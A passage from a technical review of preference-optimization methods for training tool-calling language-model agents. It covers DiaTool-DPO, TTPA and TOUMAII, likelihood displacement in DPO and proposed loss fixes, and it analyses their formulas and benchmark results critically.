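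| Decline when no tool fits | Declines | Calls, sometimes after asking | 1,129 |

Nobody has to judge these pairs, because the rejected dialogue is wrong by design. ToolPreference's labels, by contrast, relied on inferring from a later failure that a step was bad. DiaTool-DPO's labels still depend on GPT-4 Turbo's rewriting. If the rewritten request contains enough information to work out the date, an immediate search is correct and the label is wrong. Jung and colleagues also chose the mistakes in the rejected dialogues in advance, and these may differ from the mistakes the model would make.

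The two dialogues in a pair always differ in length, and the chosen one tends to be longer in some types of pair and shorter in others. In the pairs about missing details, the agent takes 4.11 turns on average in the chosen dialogue and 2.80 in the rejected one. In the pairs that teach it to decline, the averages are 1.00 and 2.33. Across the whole dataset, the chosen dialogue is longer in 10,484 pairs and shorter in 6,310.

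### The loss, with a worked example

Write $\Delta_t$ for the log-ratio of the agent's turn $t$, with superscripts $c$ and $r$ for the chosen and rejected dialogues. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_c-1} \frac{\phi(t,T_c)}{\psi(T_c)}\,\Delta_t^c \;-\; \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_r-1} \frac{\phi(t,T_r)}{\psi(T_r)}\,\Delta_t^r \;-\; \rho\right)$$

with

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}, \qquad \psi(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)$$

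The loss covers only the agent's turns. Jung and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\rho$ to 2.

The turn weight $\phi$ makes earlier turns count more, on the assumption that an early mistake leads to later ones. This assumption is plausible for an agent that guesses a date, but less so for long tasks. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt that went wrong at turns 10 and 11, where the SFT model was also notably unsure of its actions. Its method gives more weight to such uncertain turns, wherever they occur.

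Jung and colleagues took $\phi$ from DMPO, but their printed formula lacks the factor $\gamma^t$. They also describe the weights as adding up to 1, which the formula does not do by itself. Take a chosen dialogue with three agent turns and a rejected one with two, and set $\gamma$ to 0.5:

| | Chosen, $\phi$ | Rejected, $\phi$ | Chosen, $\phi/\psi$ | Rejected, $\phi/\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
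| Second turn | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Third turn | 0.57 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Sum | 2.43 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If every turn has the same log-ratio $r$, the weighted totals without $\psi$ are $2.43r$ for the chosen dialogue and $1.67r$ for the rejected one. The difference of $0.76r$, or $0.38r$ after multiplying by $\beta$, arises only because the chosen dialogue is longer. With $\psi$, both totals equal $r$, so the difference is zero.

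In their preprint, Jung and colleagues argue that without $\psi$ the model treats pairs about missing details as easy and learns too little from them. This follows only if $r$ is positive. If likelihood displacement has made most turns less probable, the longer chosen dialogue is at a disadvantage and receives larger updates. Jung and colleagues don't report the log-ratios that would show which case applied.

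The correction also counts turns rather than tokens, although turns range from a five-word question to a long paragraph and every token adds a term to the log-ratio. Other projects divide by the number of tokens instead. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses the mean log-ratio per token so that longer responses don't gain a larger reward through length. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) makes a similar correction because a model could otherwise satisfy the preference in 447 of its pairs, which concern writing style, through length alone. Its tool-choice pairs don't have this problem because the two responses differ only in the tool's name and match in length.

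In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding normalisation to a variant of DPO significantly reduced scores on two chat benchmarks. Dividing a log-ratio by its length has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$. *Limite 1B* uses a $\beta$ of 5 with its per-token mean. In DiaTool-DPO, $\psi$ reduces the effective $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.3 for a two-turn dialogue and 0.15 for a four-turn one, but leaves it at 0.5 for a one-turn refusal.

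The last term, $\rho$, is a constant target margin, an idea Jung and colleagues borrowed from SimPO, an earlier loss for chat models. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, the margin raises the loss from the usual 0.69 to 2.13. The loss falls to 0.69 only when the chosen dialogue's weighted average log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 4, because $\beta$ halves the difference. The margin is the same whether the assistant in the rejected dialogue invents a date or merely asks an unnecessary question.

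A target margin $\rho$ mainly keeps updates from shrinking as quickly. Without it, the weight on a pair's update (leaving out the factor $\beta$) falls from 0.50 to 0.27 as the implicit reward margin rises from 0 to 1. With $\rho = 2$, the weight falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so pairs the model already ranks correctly continue to influence training.

### Most of the gain came from the pairs

Jung and colleagues tested the method on *FunctionChat-Bench*, a benchmark that Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) built at Kakao. All six of its creators also worked on DiaTool-DPO. The benchmark contains 45 Korean dialogues with 200 agent turns to evaluate: 70 tool calls, 71 reports of results, 36 questions about missing details and 23 replies to small talk or requests that no tool can serve. GPT-4 grades each turn, and in the original study a person then corrected its mistakes. Scoring each type of turn separately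 is useful because a model can be good at calling tools and bad at asking questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 97% of the tool-call turns but only 58% of those that called for a question about missing details.

The main experiment used a Llama-3-8B model that had been further pretrained on tool-calling data and had undergone SFT on Korean dialogues. The table below gives the published scores, with the number of test items in brackets. "Relevance" is the benchmark's name for the 23 replies that need no tool.

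| Training | Calls (70) | Slot-filling (36) | Relevance (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.843 (59) | 0.639 (23) | 0.826 (19) |
| More SFT, on the chosen dialogues | 0.457 (32) | 0.806 (29) | 0.913 (21) |
| DPO without $\phi$, $\psi$ or $\rho$ | 0.857 (60) | 0.806 (29) | 0.870 (20) |
| DPO with $\phi$ | 0.857 (60) | 0.778 (28) | 0.870 (20) |
| DPO with $\phi$ and $\psi$ | 0.843 (59) | 0.833 (30) | 0.870 (20) |
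| DPO with $\phi$ and $\rho$ | 0.886 (62) | 0.778 (28) | 0.913 (21) |
| Full DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 (60) | 0.917 (33) | 0.913 (21) |

The full method answered ten more slot-filling items correctly than SFT alone. The difference is about three standard errors, so the small size of the test probably doesn't explain it. But Jung and colleagues acknowledge that every score comes from a single training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if they trained the model again.

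Ordinary DPO already accounts for six of those ten items. The pairs therefore seem to matter more than the changes to the loss, and the evidence for each change is weak. Adding $\phi$ reduced the number of correct slot-filling items by one. Adding $\rho$ raised relevance from 0.870 to 0.913, which Jung and colleagues present as support for target margins, but with 23 items this is a difference of one answer.

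The combination of $\psi$ and $\rho$ looks more promising, since it raised slot-filling from 28 items to 33. But $\psi$ alone added two items and $\rho$ alone added none, so either the two terms work unusually well together or much of the gain is due to chance. If the gain is real, it may not come from correcting length. Jung and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$ improved slot-filling and relevance but made tool calls worse, and that a larger $\rho$ also reduced call accuracy. Because $\psi$ lowers the effective $\beta$, both terms may just move the model further towards the new data. Training without $\psi$ at a lower $\beta$ would help separate these explanations.

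The row for extra SFT is the control that ToolPrefer-LLaMA lacked. When the model was trained only to imitate the chosen dialogues, it got better at asking questions and declining requests, but its correct calls fell from 59 to 32. Jung and colleagues think it never learned to distinguish when to ask a question from when to call a tool. That explanation fits the purpose of preference pairs, but the size of the drop is surprising because the assistant calls a tool immediately in 47% of the chosen dialogues. DPO used the same dialogues without a similar loss, which is the paper's strongest evidence that the rejected examples helped.

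The abstract's figures of 94.8% for gathering information and 91% for declining requests are proportions of GPT-4o's scores in 2024, which were 0.972 and 1.000, rather than raw scores. One table in the preprint lists the full model's slot-filling score as 0.778, but the published version gives 0.917 throughout, which agrees with the reported average.

### Without SFT first, DPO failed

When Jung and colleagues skipped SFT, Llama-3-8B made only 2 of the 70 calls correctly. The test was harsh because the model couldn't handle Korean well without SFT, so they repeated the comparison with two of their own models that could already handle Korean.

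| Model and training | Calls | Slot-filling | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, DPO only | 0.314 | 0.833 | 0.609 |
| 8 billion parameters, SFT only | 0.900 | 0.694 | 0.913 |
| 8 billion parameters, SFT then DPO | 0.886 | 0.833 | 0.826 |
| 3.1 billion parameters, DPO only | 0.357 | 0.528 | 0.391 |
| 3.1 billion parameters, SFT only | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.826 |
| 3.1 billion parameters, SFT then DPO | 0.743 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

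Without SFT, the larger model asked good questions but rarely made a correct call. ETO had a similar problem when Song and colleagues skipped the expert demonstrations. Training on the model's own better and worse attempts reduced its shopping score from 17.9 to 12.5. Training it first to imitate its own successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2. One likely reason for the poor results without imitation training is that a model that cannot yet write a valid call can reduce the DPO loss by making the rejected dialogue less likely, without becoming able to produce the chosen one.

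After SFT, DPO improved slot-filling in both Korean models, by five items in the larger and three in the smaller. These gains are well below Llama-3's ten, but they make it less likely that the main result was due to chance. Relevance fell by two items in the larger model. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its ability to decline requests because so few pairs teach this. In Llama-3, however, training on only the easier half of the data, which has no such pairs, produced the same relevance score as training on all of it. With 23 test items, neither result is conclusive.

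### Whether the pairs needed whole dialogues

In at least 14,264 of the 16,794 pairs, the rejected dialogue goes wrong in the agent's first turn, when the agent calls a tool too soon, asks an unnecessary question or makes the wrong decision about whether to decline. Jung and colleagues could have compared just that turn, as a step-level pair, so that the number of turns no longer mattered. The later turns may add little, because the agent's final report of the result can be almost identical in the chosen and rejected dialogues, which derive from the same source. Training then pushes the probabilities of similar text in opposite directions.

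Whole dialogues make more sense for the remaining 2,530 pairs, in which the user reveals details gradually and the agent stops asking questions too early. Even for these, a step-level pair could start from the turn where the agent should have asked another question.

FunctionChat-Bench supplies the correct history before each turn, so one mistake never leads to another, and the benchmark cannot show whether training on later turns helps an agent complete a conversation. Jung and colleagues use this to explain why $\phi$ made so little difference and why values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results. A fairer test would let the agent carry on from its own mistakes and compare whole dialogues with single turns taken from the same data.

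## TTPA: calls that differ by a single token

The rejected dialogues in DiaTool-DPO mostly contain the wrong kind of action, such as a tool call where the agent should ask a question. An agent can also choose the right action but get one token of it wrong. In *TTPA*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from these single-token mistakes, which they collected from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train.

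### Writing the question last

Most synthetic tool-use datasets start with a question, and a language model then looks for calls that answer it. Some of these questions can't be answered, and others reveal the name of the tool or its arguments. Huang and colleagues reversed the order. In their example, a GPT-4o model receives a list of tools and invents a scenario about holiday hotels, with details such as the city (Málaga) and the dates. It then calls the tools one at a time. The first call turns "Malaga, Spain" into a location number, and the second uses that number to search for hotels. The model then writes an answer that lists five hotels by price, and finally writes the question a traveller might have asked.

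Huang and colleagues argue that every question therefore has a valid solution. But they prompt the model to write the question as if the calls had succeeded even when they failed, which weakens this guarantee. The process produced 3,895 tasks with 114 APIs, averaging 5.56 calls per task.

### Mistakes the model nearly made

Next, Qwen attempts each task. As it writes a call, the method looks for tokens that are almost as probable as the most likely one, and samples alternative calls that use them. If $p_1$ is the probability of the top token and $p_j$ that of an alternative, the alternative qualifies when

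$$p_1 - p_j < \epsilon$$

Suppose a user wants to fly to Oslo on the first Saturday in April 2027, which is 3 April. With invented probabilities and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rule works like this:

| Position in the call | Top token | Alternative | Gap | Sampled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | `OSL` (0.98) | `TRF` (0.01) | 0.97 | No |
| Last digit of the date | `3` (0.46) | `4` (0.41) | 0.05 | Yes |
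| Last digit of the date | `3` (0.46) | `2` (0.09) | 0.37 | No |

The result is two calls that differ in one digit. Huang and colleagues don't report the value of $\epsilon$ they used.

The rejected calls are therefore mistakes the model could easily make in use. *When2Call* (2025) describes a simpler way to get similar pairs, by removing a required parameter from a correct call or changing a value in it. However, the model may be unlikely to make the resulting mistake.

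The sampling rule misses confident errors, which are arguably the mistakes that most need correcting. If Qwen gives the wrong digit a probability of 0.95 and the right one 0.03, the right digit never qualifies, so the samples contain no correct call to prefer.

### Scoring the candidates

A program then scores each sampled call $c$:

$$F(c) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\delta_i(c)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 if the call is free of error type $i$ and 0 if it is not. For parameter types and values, $\delta_i$ is the share of parameters that are correct. Huang and colleagues chose the weights $\omega_i$ by hand:

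| Check | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct tool name | 3 |
| All required parameters present | 3 |
| No invalid parameter names | 1 |
| Correct parameter types | 2 |
| Correct parameter values | 2 |

A sixth error type, broken formatting such as a missing brace, gives the whole call a score of 0 in their worked example.

The weights add up to 11, and the scores in the example run from 0 to 1, so the program presumably divides by 11. This matches the score for a hotel search that misspells its only parameter, `question`, as `questions`. The search keeps only the 3 points for the tool name, and 3/11 rounds to the reported 0.27. Two other scores don't fit. A search for hotels in New York instead of Málaga should get 9/11, or 0.82, but the example gives 0.9. A call with the wrong tool name should get 8/11, or 0.73, if its parameters still count, but the example gives 0.18.

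These discrepancies may matter little for training. In the example, the correct call becomes the chosen one and the other four become the rejected ones. Standard DPO then treats a rejected call that scored 0 the same as one that scored 0.9. The weights affect the pairs only when no candidate is fully correct.

### Large gains from an unknown source

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on 8,550 pairs. The table gives results in per cent.

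| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | After TTPA | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, I1-instruction | 50.0 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| ToolBench, I1-tool | 54.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| BFCL, one function offered | 95.3 | 95.5 | 90.5 |
| BFCL, several functions offered | 94.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| BFCL live, one function offered | 72.6 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| BFCL live, several functions offered | 72.4 | 71.7 | 76.3 |
| BFCL live, relevance | 77.7 | 94.5 | 77.8 |
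| Own test set, tool names | 29.1 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Own test set, parameter values | 46.3 | 74.2 | 64.6 |

The gains on ToolBench are far too large to be chance, even though its pass rates are unreliable as absolute numbers. When Huang and colleagues added more tools from the same category to the I1-instruction tasks, the original model's pass rate fell to 38.0%, while the trained model's stayed at 86.0%. The trained model's 4-point lead over GPT-4o-mini on the unmodified tasks is only about one standard error, since each set has 200 tasks. The relevance result is weaker than it looks because all the published scores for that test are close to multiples of 1/18, which suggests a gain of three correct answers on an 18-question test.

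The paper's ablation study compares only the original model with the fully trained one, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from the new data and how much from the preference step. Like the ToolPrefer-LLaMA study, it doesn't include a model trained by SFT on the chosen outputs alone. The new data may matter more than the preference step, as SFT did in *FinTrace*.

Much of the ToolBench gain may come from something broader than avoiding one-token mistakes, such as learning to work through a task one call at a time and then submit an answer, which the prompt used for sampling also required. BFCL checks individual calls strictly, so a model that makes fewer one-token mistakes should do better on it, but only one of the four call categories improved by more than a point. The original model had little room to improve on the two standard categories. It had plenty on live tasks with several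 functions, yet the score there fell slightly after training.

Huang and colleagues blame some of the BFCL failures on the benchmark. When a user asked for the closest Tesco stores to Letterkenny, Ireland, their model added a search radius of 5 and a limit of 3 results. Both parameters are optional, but BFCL marked the call wrong because the only values it accepts are 10 for the radius and 5 for the limit. The complaint has some merit, but the user hadn't asked for a radius or a limit.

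### Why a correct call can lose probability

Likelihood displacement is a serious concern with pairs this similar. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, observed that DPO lowered the probability of chosen outputs when they differed from the rejected ones by only small edits. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, used the same assumptions to work out what one DPO update does to a chosen output that differs from the rejected one by a single token in the middle. The tokens before the difference keep their probability, the differing token gains some, and the tokens after it lose some.

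The loss is surprising because the later tokens are correct in both outputs. Suppose the agent writes the date first and the destination second. DPO then raises the probability of `OSL` after the right date and lowers it after the wrong date. The two contexts differ by one digit, so the network represents them almost identically, and changing the probability in one also affects the other.

The push on a token is roughly proportional to how far its probability is from 1. If `OSL` has a probability of 0.95 after the right date and 0.90 after the wrong one, the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.10, so the correct airport becomes less likely. This assumes that the model is more confident about the rest of the call after the right date than after the wrong one. The more text the two calls share after the date, the more these losses add up, and they can outweigh the gain on the date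 itself.

Yuan and colleagues also give a general condition. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. After a small update,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

where $C$ is positive. The chosen output loses probability when the overlap between the gradients, $g_w \cdot g_l$, exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Outputs with many tokens in common tend to have overlapping gradients.

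To test this, they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. Training raised the probability of the chosen answer when the answers were one word ("Positive" against "Negative"). It lowered that probability when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lowered it more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The approximate condition didn't predict the decreases in the two longer cases, so it is at best a rough guide.

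By this account, some of TTPA's pairs are more at risk than others. Its calls are JSON objects with the tool name near the start, so the two calls in a pair share a long ending when one has the wrong name, but almost none when one is missing its final brace.

The probability of the preferred answer can also fall when the two answers share no text. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts a rise for one-token answers, but it treats the network's internal representations as fixed, and in this experiment they could change. Razin and colleagues also found that a measure based on the overlap of internal representations predicted displacement in chat data, while edit distance did not. Few chat pairs are likely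 to be as similar as TTPA's, so the edit-distance result doesn't rule out the effect that Pal and colleagues described.

The harm from displacement depends on which outputs gain the lost probability. It is harmless if they are calls with the same arguments in another order, but harmful if they are calls with a third date. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because both responses were refusals in most of the preference pairs.

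### Displacement in tool-calling agents

Tang tracked the chosen output's probability in DPO runs on τ²-bench. The table shows three of the 16 configurations. The chosen reward is the change in the correct action's log-probability since the start of training, and accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly.

| Training | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
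| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Better in three of four domains |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe forgetting in airline and retail |

The run with the largest margin and highest accuracy was one of the failures. By Tang's formula, a chosen reward of −1.16 means that correct actions kept only about 31% of their original probability on average. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward is a better sign of a healthy run than margin or accuracy. The evidence is correlational, since longer and faster training can also cause forgetting in other ways. Tang had removed some near-duplicate pairs in advance, so displacement in agents doesn't require calls as similar as TTPA's.

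Huang and colleagues don't report the chosen calls' probabilities or $\beta$, so we can't tell whether displacement occurred in TTPA. Their learning rate was more than ten times that of Tang's worst run, but the results on ToolBench make a general collapse unlikely.

Displacement also occurs in online training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes how, in agents trained with GRPO, a correct action can lose probability if the wrong actions are improbable and have internal representations similar to its own. The calls in TTPA's pairs probably do have similar representations, but its sampling rule excludes improbable tokens. If the same conditions apply to DPO, displacement in TTPA may be milder than the similarity of its calls suggests.

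### Changing the loss

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term for the chosen output, with weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports a run with an SFT term in which the chosen reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. There was no run without the term, so displacement might not have occurred without it either. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that the SFT term can dominate the DPO term. The upward push on the chosen output is $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin}) + \alpha$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term is 20 times as strong as the DPO term at the start, and the ratio grows with the margin. In *DeLoop* (2026), a similar term made agents start repeating actions again.

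Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, penalizes the model only when the chosen output falls below its original probability. It subtracts

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\,-\beta\,\Delta(y_w)\big)$$

from the margin, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chosen call's log-probability has fallen by 1 and the rejected call's by 4, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Ordinary DPO counts this as progress, with a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 0.5, the adjusted margin is −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.798. Cho and colleagues point out that DPO-Positive discourages a fall but doesn't require a rise, because the model can still minimise the loss by driving the rejected output's probability to zero.

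Their alternative, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), limits what the model can gain in that way. Where the DPO loss contains the trained model's probability for the rejected output, BDPO uses a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this never falls below half the reference model's probability. Lowering the rejected output's probability can then add at most $\beta \log 2$ to the margin, or about 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and any further gain must come from raising the chosen output's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that if there is only one pair and the loss falls at every step, the chosen output keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. That is a weak guarantee for a tool call, since the probability of a correct date could still drop from 0.46 to 0.23.

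BDPO scored highest in their tests on following instructions and solving maths problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 74.28 on instruction following, compared with 73.53 for DPO with an SFT term, 72.73 for DPO and 72.46 for DPO-Positive. These are small differences from single runs, and none of the tests involved tool calls.

The closest evidence on structured output is in *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to extract information as JSON. The rejected outputs were valid records with small errors, such as one wrong label. The method adds an SFT term only for tokens in the chosen output whose probability is below a threshold. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost relative to SFT in F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the main labels in clinical messages.

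| Model | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.10 | −3.62 | +5.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.32 | −0.23 | +5.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.70 | −1.55 | +4.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.25 | +0.33 | +3.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.37 | +3.42 | +6.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.29 | −0.06 | +1.28 |

DPO made four of the six models worse, and DPO-Positive barely helped. DPO mostly gave small gains on a second dataset, which consists of scientific text. TAB-PO did much better on both datasets, but the main comparison doesn't include DPO with an ordinary SFT term, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributes.

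### The case for similar pairs

Another remedy is to remove the pairs whose two responses are most similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs whose responses had the least similar internal representations, and this raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. But in TTPA, such a filter could remove the pairs that differ by a single token, which the method is designed to create.

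*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that two answers from separate sources differ in many irrelevant ways, such as style, and that DPO may learn those differences instead of what makes one answer better. Its method, BMC, makes the pairs more alike. GPT-4 corrects the rejected answer with as few changes as possible, using the original chosen answer as a guide, and the corrected version becomes the new chosen answer.

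BMC also changes the loss. Each token that differs between the two answers gets a weight of

$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p},\,\delta\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the token and $\delta$ is a cap. Shared tokens keep a weight of 1. In the flight example, the correct digit has a probability of 0.46, so it would count about three times as much as a shared token if the cap allowed it. Jiang and colleagues report that BMC outperformed DPO on question answering, maths and following instructions. They also tried the reverse, in which a language model rewrites the chosen answer into a worse one, and got notably poorer results. They attribute this to language models being bad at the task. That explanation may not apply to TTPA, whose errors come from the model's own uncertainty.

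Similar pairs make it clear which choice was wrong, but ordinary DPO also acts on the shared tokens that follow. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients align with those of the chosen output, and scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks in areas such as maths and coding. Yuan and colleagues suggest learning a mask that restricts the comparison to the tokens that matter. For tool calls, a program could build that mask by comparing the two calls field by field, so that DPO acts on the wrong digit in the date but not on the airport code.

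## TOUMAII: scoring a call against a reference call

TTPA could score candidate calls because each of its tasks came with a known answer. Ordinary demonstrations can also provide references, since a program can compare each recorded call with other calls made at the same point. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a dataset of about 4.5 million preference pairs, roughly ten times as many as the largest earlier collection for tool calls. A reference makes labeling easy, but it shows only one way to take a step, and other calls may work just as well.

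### Six small models supply the mistakes

The demonstrations come from Toucan, a collection of 1.5 million agent trajectories. IBM Research, which created Toucan with the University of Washington, says the trajectories include real calls to about 2,000 web services. Pötzsch and colleagues used Toucan's quality ratings to keep only well-formed, successful trajectories.

For each turn where the recorded agent called a tool, six small models each generated a response from the earlier conversation and the list of tools. Three of the models are from IBM's Granite family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. If a model's response differed from the recorded call, the two became a pair, with the recorded call as the chosen output and the model's response as the rejected one. About three-quarters of the final pairs come from conversations with several turns.

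Pötzsch and colleagues picked small models because they make many natural mistakes. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, mostly failed to call any tool, and this error accounts for up to 75% of its rejected responses. The larger models more often chose the right function but got an argument wrong.

The six models produced 9.65 million candidate pairs, and fewer than half survived the filters.

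| Filter | Pairs affected |
|---|---|
| The response matches the reference on every score | 2,795,897 |
| The reference contains a text argument of more than 30 words | 1,652,192 |
| The response makes calls that the reference makes in a later turn | 81,318 |
| The same pair appears in both the single-turn and multi-turn data | 661,861 |

Some pairs broke more than one of the first three rules, which together removed 4,471,340. After the removal of duplicates, 4,515,503 pairs remained.

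Under the first rule, even these small models reproduced the reference 29% of the time. The second rule deals with free text. Two good drafts of an email will almost never match word for word, so a mismatch doesn't measure quality. The 30-word limit still lets through short text such as search queries, so "Lisbon weather tomorrow" and "weather forecast Lisbon" would count as different values. The third rule avoids penalizing an agent for taking the right steps in a different order, such as checking hotel prices before flights.

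Pötzsch and colleagues also ran the pipeline on ToolACE, another set of demonstrations, and kept 100,846 of 130,782 candidates. The free-text rule affected only 264 pairs there, so the number of pairs it affects depends heavily on which tools a dataset contains.

### Comparing two calls field by field

Once a program has parsed a response, it can compare the function names, argument names (usually called keys) and argument values with those of the reference. If a response contains several calls, the program must also pair them with the reference calls.

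Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, combined these checks into a reward for training agents with GRPO, and Pötzsch and colleagues use the same formula to score their pairs. A response earns 1 point if its format is correct and 0 otherwise. The rest of the score depends on how many match points the calls earn:

- For function names, the number that the response and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either.
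- For keys, the same fraction, calculated for each reference call and added up.
- For values, one point for every argument in the reference that has the same value in the response.

If the reference has $n$ calls with $k$ arguments in total, a perfect response earns $1 + n + k$ match points. The formula turns the points into a number between −3 and 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{\text{match points}}{1+n+k} - 3$$

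When there are several calls, the program pairs them with the reference calls in whichever way earns the most points, so their order doesn't matter. Adding the format point gives a total between −3 and 4, which Pötzsch and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the latest price of Bitcoin. The reference call sets `crypto_id` to "bitcoin" and `vs_currency` to "usd". The Gemma model wrote the same call with "USD" in capitals. The response earns one point for the function name, one for the keys and one for the value "bitcoin", but nothing for the currency. That makes 3 match points out of 4, so

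$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5$$

With the format point the total is 2.5, and rescaling gives $(2.5 + 3)/7$, or 0.79.

The table adds three more of their examples, along with two invented variations on the Bitcoin call.

| Response | Match points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "USD" instead of "usd" | 3 of 4 | 0.79 |
| "Lisbon" again, after the tool has rejected it | 3 of 4 | 0.79 |
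| One of two weather calls missing, wrong forecast length in the other | 2.5 of 7 | 0.45 |
| No tool call at all | 0 | 0.00 |
| Invented: Bitcoin call without the currency | 2.5 of 4 | 0.68 |
| Invented: Bitcoin call without any arguments | 1 of 4 | 0.36 |

The two Lisbon examples come from the same conversation. A user wants a weather forecast for a meeting in Lisbon and the current temperature at the venue. The forecast tool replies, in Portuguese, that it cannot find a city called "Lisbon". The recorded agent then tries "Lisboa", while Granite-4.1-3B repeats "Lisbon". Repeating a value that has just failed is a definite mistake, whereas "USD" matters only if the price service is case-sensitive. Both responses score 0.79 because each has one wrong value out of two.

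One of the invented variations is a call with no arguments. The price tool's schema gives "bitcoin" and "usd" as default values, so this call should fetch exactly the same price as the reference. But it scores 0.36, less than half the score of the call that is certain to fail.

The penalty for a wrong value also shrinks as the number of arguments grows. For a single call with $k$ arguments, one wrong value reduces the score by $6/(7(k+2))$. The flight search with the day and month swapped has three arguments, so it would score 0.83, higher than the "USD" example. With ten arguments, a call with one wrong value would score 0.93, even if the error sent a payment to the wrong account.

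The formula can miss extra calls because it counts each function name once and compares only as many calls as the reference has. An agent that booked the same flight twice would get full marks. Pötzsch and colleagues add a second score, a weighted average of checks on format, function names and arguments, with a stricter test of names. This score can detect extra calls and changes of order, and users can change its weights during training to move from easy pairs to harder ones.

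Qian and colleagues designed their score for online training, where it directly determines how strongly each attempt is reinforced. In Pötzsch and colleagues' DPO experiment, as in TTPA, the scores only helped select the pairs.

### Valid calls that don't match

The chosen call always scores 1.0, because the program compares it with itself. The score therefore doesn't show whether the reference is bad or whether another call is equally good. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems but don't estimate how many pairs they affect.

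Some false rejections come from different spellings of the same value. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) use a scorer that ignores capitalization and treats a number in quotation marks as a number. It would count "usd" and "USD" as identical, so the Bitcoin pair would have no wrong answer. Neither convention suits every tool. The schema in the example gives "usd" as the default but doesn't list the other accepted values, so we can't tell from it alone whether the tool accepts "USD".

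*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict checker with a more flexible one on a larger scale. The researchers wanted to train a small model that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to handle it, which required grading calls from several datasets. Across five datasets, BFCL's checker accepted 35% of GPT-5.3-chat's responses, while their own accepted 86%. The extra responses it accepted had reordered lists, omitted default values, small differences in text or date format, or nested structures that BFCL's checker cannot handle.

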